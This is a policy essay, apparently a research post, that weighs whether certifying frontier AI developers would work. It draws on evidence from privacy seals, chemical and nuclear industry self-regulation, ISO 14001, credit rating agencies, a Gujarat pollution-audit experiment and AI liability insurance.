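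TRUSTe did little to keep bad sites out. It relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, and Edelman reports that it revoked only two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe also concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, writing that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. If so, certification may have improved sites that still remained worse than average. Edelman's comparison couldn't have detected this improvement because it didn't compare members before and after they joined.

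The annual checks were unreliable too. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped them more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013, while claiming on its website that it rechecked every holder each year. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, less than $200 per missed check. The FTC's final order (2015) also barred the company from misrepresenting its certification process.

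A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, seems to have done better. It examined applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Three of its 287 members in Edelman's sample were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for other sites, but the difference could easily be luck. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, Edelman estimated that BBBOnLine members were less likely to be trustworthy than other sites, though that could also be chance.

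BBBOnLine's strictness also kept it small. It had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates, and eventually stopped accepting new applicants for its privacy seal. This would be less of a problem for a frontier AI certifier, which might have a dozen applicants in total and could spend months on each.

### Telling selection from treatment

Suppose accident-prone factories average ten accidents a year and other factories average five. All the accident-prone ones join a scheme that prevents three accidents a year at each. Members now average seven accidents and non-members five, so a simple comparison of the two groups would make the scheme look harmful even though it prevents accidents. If the safer factories had joined instead, a scheme that prevented no accidents would have looked effective.

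Following the same firms over time is better. In the example, members drop from ten accidents to seven while non-members stay at five, so comparing the changes gives the right answer. But this method fails if firms join when they are about to improve anyway, perhaps because they have just hired a good safety director. It also fails if they join after an unusually bad year, since the next year will probably be better whatever they do.

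Researchers can get around this with an instrumental variable, which is something that makes firms more likely to join but affects their accidents in no other way. They then use only the differences in membership that it produces. A lottery for places in the scheme would be ideal. Real instruments are less convincing, because nobody can prove from the data that they affect accidents only through membership.

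Sometimes a scheme changes its rules for all existing members. Researchers can then compare how members changed after the new rule with how non-members changed over the same years. This tests only the new rule, not the whole scheme, but firms can't choose when the rule applies to them.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the industry was poor and getting worse. Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that people consider unsafe or unable to control themselves.

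Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and over 100 management practices, none of which set a limit on pollution. A company had to reduce its waste continually, but it chose its own targets and could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed themselves every year and sent in the results with the chief executive's signature, and no outsider had to check them.

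In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. American plants have to report their toxic emissions to the government. King and Lenox weighted the reported emissions by how poisonous each chemical was, and compared each plant with others of its size and line of business.

Dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, and members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, but that test relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The results suggest that Responsible Care didn't make its members improve faster, and it may not have slowed them down either.

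Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, with both members and non-members reducing theirs. Non-members' reductions sped up after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have directed public attention to the firms outside it. A member could therefore have credited the scheme for large reductions that it would have made anyway. Certified AI developers will probably get better at safety too, because the whole field is learning, so their progress alone won't be evidence that certification works.

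Later researchers tried to separate the effect of Responsible Care from existing differences between members and non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their instruments was whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. They estimate that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the scheme. Pollution in the sample fell by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase is equivalent to losing between three and four years of progress. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain, because firms that join a trade association early may differ from other firms in ways that also affect pollution, but the result doesn't suggest that Responsible Care was making plants cleaner.

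The same two economists found almost the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that participation prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. When they instead matched members with non-members that had similar measured characteristics, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% assuming the same starting rate. Matching can't correct for unmeasured differences, so it isn't obviously the better method.

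The larger estimate also looks imprecise. Accidents of the kinds the codes mostly targeted supposedly fell by 5.75 per 100 plants, more than accidents of all kinds combined. Still, both methods point to fewer accidents, and this is the best evidence that a voluntary scheme without outside checks can do some good.

It makes sense that the scheme could reduce accidents but not pollution. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so managers already want to prevent it and will use good advice on how to do so. Routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours, so managers have less reason to cut them. AI certification may likewise do least to reduce dangers to people who aren't customers.

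### What outside auditors added

From 2005 the association required members to get third-party certification. According to a 2006 article in Quality Digest, the old programme had stopped producing improvements in some areas and had little support from outsiders. Government regulation had also caught up with it. In 1988, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond what the law required, but by 2002 only 25% did.

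King and Lenox welcomed the move towards outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits their research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect.

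Accidents are rare, so Li and her colleagues could have missed a modest benefit. The emissions result is harder to dismiss because plants report emissions every year. The auditors were probably checking management systems rather than the pollution itself. An honest auditor who checks only that a company has a plan for reducing waste will pass a company whose plan is weak.

This should worry supporters of AI certification, because hiring outside auditors is the part of the White House accord that looks most like progress. The six companies will write their own standards, much as chemical companies set their own targets.

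### ISO 14001

The environmental management standard ISO 14001 also requires plans, responsibilities and internal audits, but sets no limits on pollution. A plant can declare that it complies, but the standards organisation strongly encourages outside certification, which involves an audit every year. Initial certification costs a plant between $25,000 and more than $100,000. A plant that breaks the standard between audits faces no clear penalty.

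Despite this, the results look better than those for Responsible Care. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied over 3,000 American plants that were major sources of air pollution and found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The difference remained after the study accounted for the plants' earlier emissions, their record of obeying the law, and the possibility that the plants that joined would have improved anyway.

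Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, from the same year, examined how often 3,709 plants, 151 of them certified, broke clean-air rules. Certified plants were in violation 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. Correcting for which plants joined raised the estimated benefit to about 25 days a year.

Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the correction. It uses a plant's emissions as the instrument, which assumes that emissions affect whether a plant seeks certification but not whether it breaks the rules. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by pointing out that the rules mostly specify equipment and paperwork, not pollution levels. They also got similar results without it, but the correction then depends on a technical assumption about how unmeasured influences are distributed. Certification probably helped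 these plants obey the law, but the 25-day estimate is not reliable.

King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, could separate the effect of having a management system from the effect of certifying it, because many American plants had a system but never got it certified. Plants with a system did better the following year. Certification made no detectable further difference, although King and colleagues warn that they had only a few years of data. They consider their results consistent with those of Potoski and Prakash, who hadn't separated the system from the certificate.

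Some plants may have set up a system only to get the certificate. If so, certification deserves part of the credit for the improvement, even if the audit itself added nothing. Similarly, an AI developer could start keeping proper test records in order to pass an audit, which would be an improvement whatever the auditor then did.

King and colleagues also found that certified plants were dirtier than others in their industry, which contradicts the suspicion that clean plants were collecting ISO 14001 certificates for work they had already done. A customer would have been right to infer from the certificate that a plant had a working system and was probably improving, but wrong more often than not to infer that the plant was clean.

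Plants were more likely to get certified when their buyers were far away or abroad, and when they supplied car makers, some of which had announced a preference for certified plants. So firms will make some effort to reassure customers who can't inspect them. This gives some support to the part of the case for certification that depends on large business customers.

Some of the research that Cihon and colleagues reviewed also suggests that richer firms are more likely to follow a standard in practice, because they can afford to. Frontier developers have plenty of money, but several times a year their safety staff may face something like a choice between following a standard and falling behind competitors, which a plant's environmental managers don't usually face with ISO 14001.

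### Accredited hospitals

American hospitals that want to treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, can either get accredited by a private organisation or have a state agency inspect them. In a 2018 paper in the medical journal BMJ, Lam and co-authors compared outcomes for about 4.2 million Medicare patients at 4,400 hospitals. Among patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected hospitals. The difference did not meet the paper's threshold for statistical significance. For six common types of surgery, the death rate was 2.4% in both groups.

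The comparison covers a single point in time, so it can't separate the effect of accreditation from existing differences between the hospitals. Accredited hospitals tend to be larger, and that alone might account for a gap of 0.4 percentage points. Hospitals inspected by private accreditors and those inspected by the state had very similar results. This doesn't show that inspection is useless, because nearly all the hospitals were inspected. It also doesn't support expecting private AI certifiers to do far better or far worse than government ones.

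### The nuclear operators' institute

Supporters of self-regulation often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant every couple of years. Companies can expect to pay more to insure a plant with a poor grade.

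Joseph Rees studied INPO in detail and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox accept his account and use it to explain what the chemical industry's Responsible Care program lacked. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition between them. A government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, could also punish a company that ignored INPO. INPO has twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant. Both times the commission then inspected the plant itself, and in one case it ordered the plant to shut down.

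The evidence that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) made plants safer is weaker than its reputation suggests. All American nuclear operators belong to it, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so even if the plants became much safer, nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. It is clearer why the chemical industry's Responsible Care program disappointed.

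### Would frontier AI meet the conditions?

The schemes differ in how well outsiders inspect the members, what happens to a member that fails, whether a regulator backs the scheme, and how much one member's failure harms the others.

| Scheme | Outside inspection | Penalty for failing | Regulator behind it | Cost of one member's failure to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | Little | Two revocations in ten years | One that punished false claims, slowly | Slight |
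| Responsible Care | None required until 2005 | No expulsions by 2000 | None enforcing the codes | Shared bad reputation |
| ISO 14001 | Annual audits | No clear penalty between audits | Agencies that enforce environmental law | Slight |
| INPO | Inspections by peers | Dearer insurance, or a report to the regulator | One that can shut a plant | Shared reputation and money |
| Frontier AI, December 2026 | Promised by six companies | Not set out | None with a standing power to stop a release | Shared reputation, but rivals may gain |

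Frontier AI comes closest on inspection, but Responsible Care's later history suggests that inspection does little when the standard is weak. King and Lenox think that a scheme needs "informed outsiders", people who are independent enough to be fair and know enough to judge what they see. INPO's inspectors know how to run a reactor. Some people outside the AI companies, for example at METR and the UK AI Security Institute, have comparable skill, but there are probably too few of them to inspect every frontier developer thoroughly.

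King and Lenox also had a public record of every large plant's toxic emissions. They point out that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable record, and a dozen developers are too few to repeat their statistical analysis, but common rules on reporting incidents would at least let outsiders compare certified and uncertified companies case by case. If the Standards Authority writes good reporting rules, those rules may be more useful than its list of approved auditors.

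Those reports could be misleading. King and Lenox worried that Responsible Care's members looked like heavy polluters partly because they measured their emissions more honestly. Similarly, an AI developer that never searched its transcripts for incidents would report fewer than Anthropic did and look safer. The rules would need to specify how thoroughly companies must search for incidents.

A body founded by three AI companies would have trouble penalizing its members. Antitrust law often restricts how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement, which is one reason Responsible Care relied on gentle pressure. The body would also find it hard to expel one of its founders. It could use smaller penalties, such as publishing a failed audit or requiring a new one within weeks. TRUSTe could have done that too, but such penalties are not much use if the staff never want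 to apply them.

AI is furthest from meeting the condition that a regulator backs the scheme. The government can act when it is alarmed enough, as it did over Anthropic's Fable 5, but without a published standard, a certifier can't tell a developer which failed audit would lead to the same treatment. The FTC can already act against a certifier that lies about its own checks, as it did with TRUSTe. But that case came eight years after the first missed checks, and it addressed whether TRUSTe did the checks, not whether they were any good. The supervised body that Thomas proposes would meet this condition, as would a licensing law, but the Standards Authority as reported would not.

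AI companies share a reputation, as chemical companies did after Bhopal. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that the costs of failed self-regulation often fall on the whole industry, not just the firm responsible. This gives firms a reason to act together, but it also tempts each one to let the others do the work.

A shared reputation has another weakness. Fishermen suffer directly when their neighbours overfish, but a chemical company suffers from another company's pollution only if the public notices and blames the whole industry. King and Lenox note that the trade association could therefore protect its members by trying to change public perceptions instead of fixing the problem. AI companies could do the same, and it would cost them less than delaying a model.

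Nuclear operators have money at stake in one another's safety. If the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, federal law makes the owners of the country's other reactors help pay. AI developers have no such arrangement, and they compete much harder, so if one company has a moderately serious accident, its customers may move to a rival.

Developers could agree that each will pay part of the damages when any member's model causes serious harm. Each company would then have a selfish reason to want strict inspectors in its rivals' offices. It would also have a reason to keep reckless companies out of the scheme. That would help with selection but leave the most dangerous developers uninspected, so only a regulator could oversee them.

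## Who pays the certifier

Certification also depends on the certifier refusing developers that fail, and the usual way of paying certifiers discourages this. The company that wants the certificate normally chooses the certifier and pays its fee. TRUSTe sold its seals to the sites it judged, and it hardly ever revoked one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market for third-party audits they know of, the audited company hires the auditor directly.

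In a hypothetical example, an auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. If it fails the developer, the developer will hire somebody else, and the auditor will lose $10 million. If it wrongly passes the developer, there is a one-in-five chance that somebody finds out. Honesty is then the more profitable choice only if exposure would cost the auditor more than $50 million.

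Much of an AI audit depends on judgement, such as whether a gap in a safety case is serious. Most auditors wouldn't fake a test result for money, but they can settle every doubtful point in the client's favour without lying. Small auditors are under the most pressure to do this. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many AI assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

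Credit ratings offer some evidence that this pressure matters. Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

### One certifier or several

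A single certifier would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient one, but a certifier with no competitors can profit from revealing very little about what it certifies. The economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed this in a 1999 model in which a certifier sets a fee and decides in advance how much to disclose.

In a simplified version, the value to buyers of a developer's safety work is spread evenly from 0 to 2, but buyers can't see how good the work is. If the certifier publishes each developer's exact quality, it earns the most by charging 0.5. The better half of developers pay, so it earns an average of 0.25 per developer. It could instead publish only a list of the developers that paid. If buyers assume that any developer missing from the list is as bad as possible, every developer will pay almost 1 to be on it. The certifier then earns nearly four times as much, but buyers learn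 nothing from the list because every developer is on it.

A non-profit certifier that depends on its members' dues has a reason to choose a pass mark that all of them can reach, even though it needn't maximise its fees.

In Lizzeri's model, competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, because good sellers can switch to a certifier that reveals how good they are. This requires buyers to know how strict each certifier is. If they don't, the most lenient certifier may attract the most sellers.

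The rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's faced new competition when a smaller agency, Fitch, began to grow quickly in the late 1990s. In the median industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries in which Fitch grew by different amounts. As Fitch's share rose, the older agencies' ratings moved closer to the top grade and gave investors less information about the bonds' value.

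S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one estimate, companies rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely as those rated investment-grade to default within three years when Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn found that accounting figures predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which is evidence against the explanation that defaults there were harder to predict. They suggest that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, so the older agencies had less reason to protect theirs. Issuers may also have shopped for favourable ratings, although S&P and Moody's still rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch did.

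The experience of credit rating agencies suggests that competition may not keep AI verifiers honest. Defaults are rare and may come years after a rating, so investors are slow to spot a lenient agency. AI catastrophes should be rarer still, which could make a lenient verifier even harder to spot. LawAI notes that Connecticut's pilot could approve up to five independent verification organizations. They might compete on cost and technical skill, but the state would have to check for itself that they weren't also competing on leniency.

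### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a different way of paying auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories have had to get an outside audit every year since 1996. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, the old rules required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator decertify firms that filed false reports.

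These safeguards weren't enough. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers left about half of them under the old system and changed four things for the others:

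1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within a pollution limit. The new system reduced that share by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using better firms.

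The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or by 0.11 to 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power less than 10% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but more than 70% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty. The White House accord specifies no penalty, so better auditors alone might not change developers' behaviour much.

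The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say exactly how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. This fits Bova and colleagues' argument for penalising auditors that miss problems.

The changes also support one another. An auditor that isn't chosen by the client doesn't lose future work by failing it, so a much smaller penalty is enough to deter false reports. But without re-checks, the auditor could take the higher fee and skip the measurements.

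Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 of benefits. They followed it for only two years, and warn that auditors and the people re-checking their work might eventually collude. Gujarat has since adopted part of the system. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, guidelines issued in 2015 require random assignment. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that the regulator adopted a predetermined fee.

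### Could this work for AI?

Some parts of an AI audit are as easy to re-check as a pollution reading. A second team could repeat a jailbreak test, or look for routes to a model that the first auditor missed. But two honest reviewers can disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, so penalising every disagreement would mostly teach auditors to guess what the second reviewer will think. Accuracy bonuses should therefore depend on checkable facts.

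Random assignment is harder for AI because there are few qualified auditors. Forty-two audit firms worked in the first year of the Gujarat experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes together have only a few hundred people evaluating the safety of frontier AI full-time. These organisations also have different specialities. Apollo Research mainly studies deception, for example, while SecureBio studies biological risks, so it would be silly to choose between them by lottery for an audit of biological safeguards.

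An independent body could still choose the auditor for each job. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when auditors need a lot of time to learn how a client works, as they probably would with frontier developers.

The difficult part of setting up a common fund would be getting the developers to give up control over whom it hired. Money should be less of an obstacle. If six developers each paid in $50 million a year, the fund could employ 300 people at $1 million each.

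### Insurance instead of hired verifiers

LawAI objects that most proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs) would let developers choose and pay the organisations that certify them. LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. A verifier that passes a dangerous developer still collects its fee, whereas an insurer that misjudges one has to pay the claims. Developers could still shop for a cheap policy, but an insurer that won customers by ignoring risks would eventually lose money on their claims.

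Many insurers now want to cover less AI risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank paper, reports that more than 60 insurers applied this year to exclude AI from their policies. According to the paper, generative AI fails three of the nine tests that insurers use to decide whether they can cover a risk. Insurers don't know how often losses will occur or how large they could be, and they can't verify that customers' safety controls exist.

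CSIS wants governments to license IVOs partly so that insurers can get this information. Insurers might therefore need the verifiers that mandatory insurance was supposed to replace. But the insurer could hire the verifier, and would have a much stronger reason than the developer to want an honest report.

Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that every new risk starts without data on past losses. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000 years. AI is also easier to test than a reactor, since insurers can pay people to attack a live model.

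Trout works for an AI insurance start-up, but this is a reasonable answer to the worry about data, at least for ordinary losses. The speed of change is a more serious problem, as Trout concedes, because past losses may not predict what the next model will do. Trout argues that even crude premiums, based on factors such as a company's size, would discourage developers from taking on too much risk. But they wouldn't reward a careful developer over a careless one of the same size, so they are a poor substitute for certification.

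Insurers also can't cover a catastrophe. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million, and that OpenAI's cover is reportedly capped at about $300 million. Trout estimates that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States roughly $16 trillion. If an AI model caused a disaster that large, a $300 million policy would pay for about 1/53,000 of the damage. The insurer would lose the same amount in a disaster a thousand times smaller, so it would have little financial reason to distinguish between them.

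There are several proposals for getting more money behind the risk:

- **A mutual insurer.** Trout suggests that developers set up a non-profit insurer that they own together. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, makes a similar proposal and also has ties to an AI insurance company. Each developer would have money at stake in its rivals' safety, as nuclear operators do. But the developers would also own the insurer, so they might agree to go easy on one another.
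- **Catastrophe bonds.** AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that investors put up money in advance, earn regular payments from the developer and risk losing their money if a defined disaster happens. Regulators could make such cover compulsory.
- **A government scheme.** Trout (2024) proposes making developers above a certain size join a government programme that charges them according to their risk. Trout points out that a government couldn't pay for an existential disaster either. The charge could still discourage dangerous work beforehand, if officials could estimate the risk well enough to set it.

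An insurance mandate would also need to stop developers from insuring themselves. Google and Microsoft already insure some of their risks through subsidiaries, and a subsidiary is hardly an independent check on its parent company.

Finally, insurers want to reduce claims, and preventing harm is only one way to do that. Trout describes cyber insurers providing lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An AI insurer could do the same unless the law required developers to disclose incidents. I think insurance would be a useful addition to certification for everyday harms, but not a good substitute when the harms are catastrophic.

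### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Philanthropists already pay for some outside assessments of AI developers, but an assessor funded this way still needs the developer's permission to examine its internal work. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may avoid awkward findings for fear of losing access to future models.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside assessors work inside their companies, though on different terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

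In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the research group Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Each assessor has an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay a report.

METR's access at Anthropic seems better for finding problems that nobody thought to put in a contract, such as the missing filters on contractors' chats. OpenAI's arrangement makes it easier for one assessor to contradict another. An ideal scheme would give several assessors METR's level of access.

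Some redaction is unavoidable if outsiders are to see trade secrets and security details. It does less harm if the assessor can tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable, as METR has done. Delays are more worrying, because a report published after the next model is released may be of little use. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor that hopes to be invited back may find it hard to refuse.

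Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't dismiss them over a report it dislikes. METR's position would be more like theirs if its access were guaranteed for several years, whatever it found.

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of assessors that includes METR and Transluce. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer, and no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for them to be open about the terms of their access. These conditions are sensible, but they don't stop a developer from replacing an assessor it finds too critical.

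Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the Forum's members are independent. Many have financial ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety, and their staff move between evaluators, funders and AI companies. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) adds that the Forum's independence standard does not bar evaluators who recently worked for the company they are judging or have a job offer from it. The standard also lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

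The Forum should close these gaps, and a ban on job negotiations during an assessment would be a small burden. But Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the evaluations "clearly captured". METR's October review severely criticised Anthropic's risk report, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. It is also unclear which way funders would push evaluators, since a donor with a stake in an AI company might prefer a lenient report, while one who is frightened of AI might prefer a harsh one. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, so even an accurate report from them may not persuade everyone.

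### Who counts as an auditor

An independent auditor can still be incompetent. Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord calls for outside assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding team and another a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking, and both could claim to have kept their promise.

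Desai's complaint is right, even though stricter rules on qualifications would probably benefit Schellman, the audit firm Desai runs, which certified Anthropic's management system. Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose conflicts of interest, use clear methods and have their work independently reviewed. These rules would help to exclude bad auditors, but developers would still choose and pay the rest.

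Qualifications would also need to cover both technical evaluation and auditing. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while professional auditors know how to check a company's controls. A firm that has audited accounts for decades may not know how to test a model for deception, and a good AI researcher may never have checked whether a company's records are complete.

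Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* similarly objects that OpenAI's proposed federal rules would let developers hire their own auditors without the conflict-of-interest protections that would apply to government-licensed evaluators. Fathom promotes licensing, but a licensed verifier that developers choose and pay still has a reason to be lenient.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How it helps | Main weakness for frontier AI |
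|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | The auditor's pay doesn't come directly from its client | Developers may still choose the auditor |
| Random assignment | A reputation for leniency wins no clients | There are few auditors, with different specialities |
| Rotation | No auditor depends on one client for long | Each new auditor has to learn how the company works |
| Re-checks | Auditors risk being caught if they file false reports | Many important findings are matters of judgement |
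| Accreditation | Unqualified auditors can't take part | Developers can choose the most lenient accredited auditor |
| Ratings without consent | Developers can't buy or decline a grade | Raters see little private information |

Rotation looks weak on its own, since Gujarat already rotated auditors when nearly three in ten audit readings were false passes. An auditor that must give up a client after three years still wants a reputation that attracts the next one. Pooled fees have a similar weakness if developers choose which auditor gets the money. The most promising combination is the one Gujarat tested, in which an independent body chose the auditor, paid a fixed fee and re-checked some of the work. For AI, such a body would probably have to match auditors to jobs by skill, and use a lottery only where several were equally suitable.

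The Standards Authority for Frontier AI plans to address this by accrediting auditors, but that could make things worse if the developers control accreditation. An auditor that was too strict with one founder might worry about losing its accreditation, and with it the chance to work for any of them. Brundage and colleagues propose that a separate non-profit oversee the auditors, modelled on the body that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the 2002 accounting reforms. Its standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would be much better than letting the developers approve their own auditors, but somebody would still need to choose the auditor for each company.

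An organization can avoid having AI developers as clients by publishing ratings without their consent. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, publishes an AI Safety Index in which experts grade the leading companies. Brundage and colleagues think it can help the public compare companies, but it doesn't involve a structured inspection of private evidence. A careful company that publishes little could therefore get a worse grade than a careless one that publishes an impressive framework.

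Such ratings can still help keep paid certifiers honest. Edelman could check TRUSTe's seal only because SiteAdvisor didn't need TRUSTe's permission to test websites. An independent tester could compare the publicly accessible behavior of certified and uncertified AI models. It wouldn't find failures hidden inside a company, but it could catch a certifier approving products with obvious faults.

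## False assurance

Even if an independent tester catches a careless certifier, people will already have relied on its certificates. Worley worried that an industry body would make AI safety look further along than it is and would reward the wrong work. Either could produce false assurance, where people trust a developer more than the evidence behind its certificate supports.

### Undeserved and over-read certificates

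Sometimes a company gets a certificate it doesn't deserve. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, gives an example from the food industry in AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In 2008, the Peanut Corporation of America sold peanuts contaminated with salmonella despite a certification system. When its tests came back positive, the chief executive told staff to repeat them until they got a negative result, and the company also reused old negative results. Nine people died, and the chief executive was later sentenced to 28 years in prison. An AI developer could rerun a safety test until its model passed, then show the auditor only the last run.

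The public can also read too much into a certificate that a company deserves. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one part of a company as if it covered the whole. For example, the auditor may find good controls on the main product while staff use a riskier model internally. Engineers may relax a filter after the audit. A model that is safe as a chatbot may become dangerous once somebody connects it to tools and lets it work alone for hours. Or the company may protect its public website well but its model weights badly, so that a thief could steal the weights and run the model without safeguards. According to their paper, thieves have already taken research from at least two frontier AI companies.

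The paper's sample conclusion for the lowest assurance level is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An audit like this can't detect abilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out, or anything the company deliberately hides. But a marketing department could shorten the conclusion to "independently audited for cyber risk", which would be misleading but not strictly false.

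Brundage and colleagues describe a long-standing "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public thinks an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. The gap has persisted through major reforms, so careful wording probably won't be enough to prevent a similar gap in AI certification.

Stricter audits reduce the number of undeserved certificates, but they don't stop people from taking a certificate to mean more than it does. They may even encourage this mistake, because people give more weight to certificates from a strict certifier.

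### How much a pass should reassure people

Suppose 80 out of 100 developers do adequate safety work. (The real industry is much smaller, and nobody knows the true share.) A lenient certifier passes 95% of the adequate developers and 60% of the rest, so 76 adequate and 12 inadequate developers get certificates. Since 76 of the 88 certified developers are adequate, a certificate should raise someone's confidence that a developer is adequate only slightly, from 80% to about 86%.

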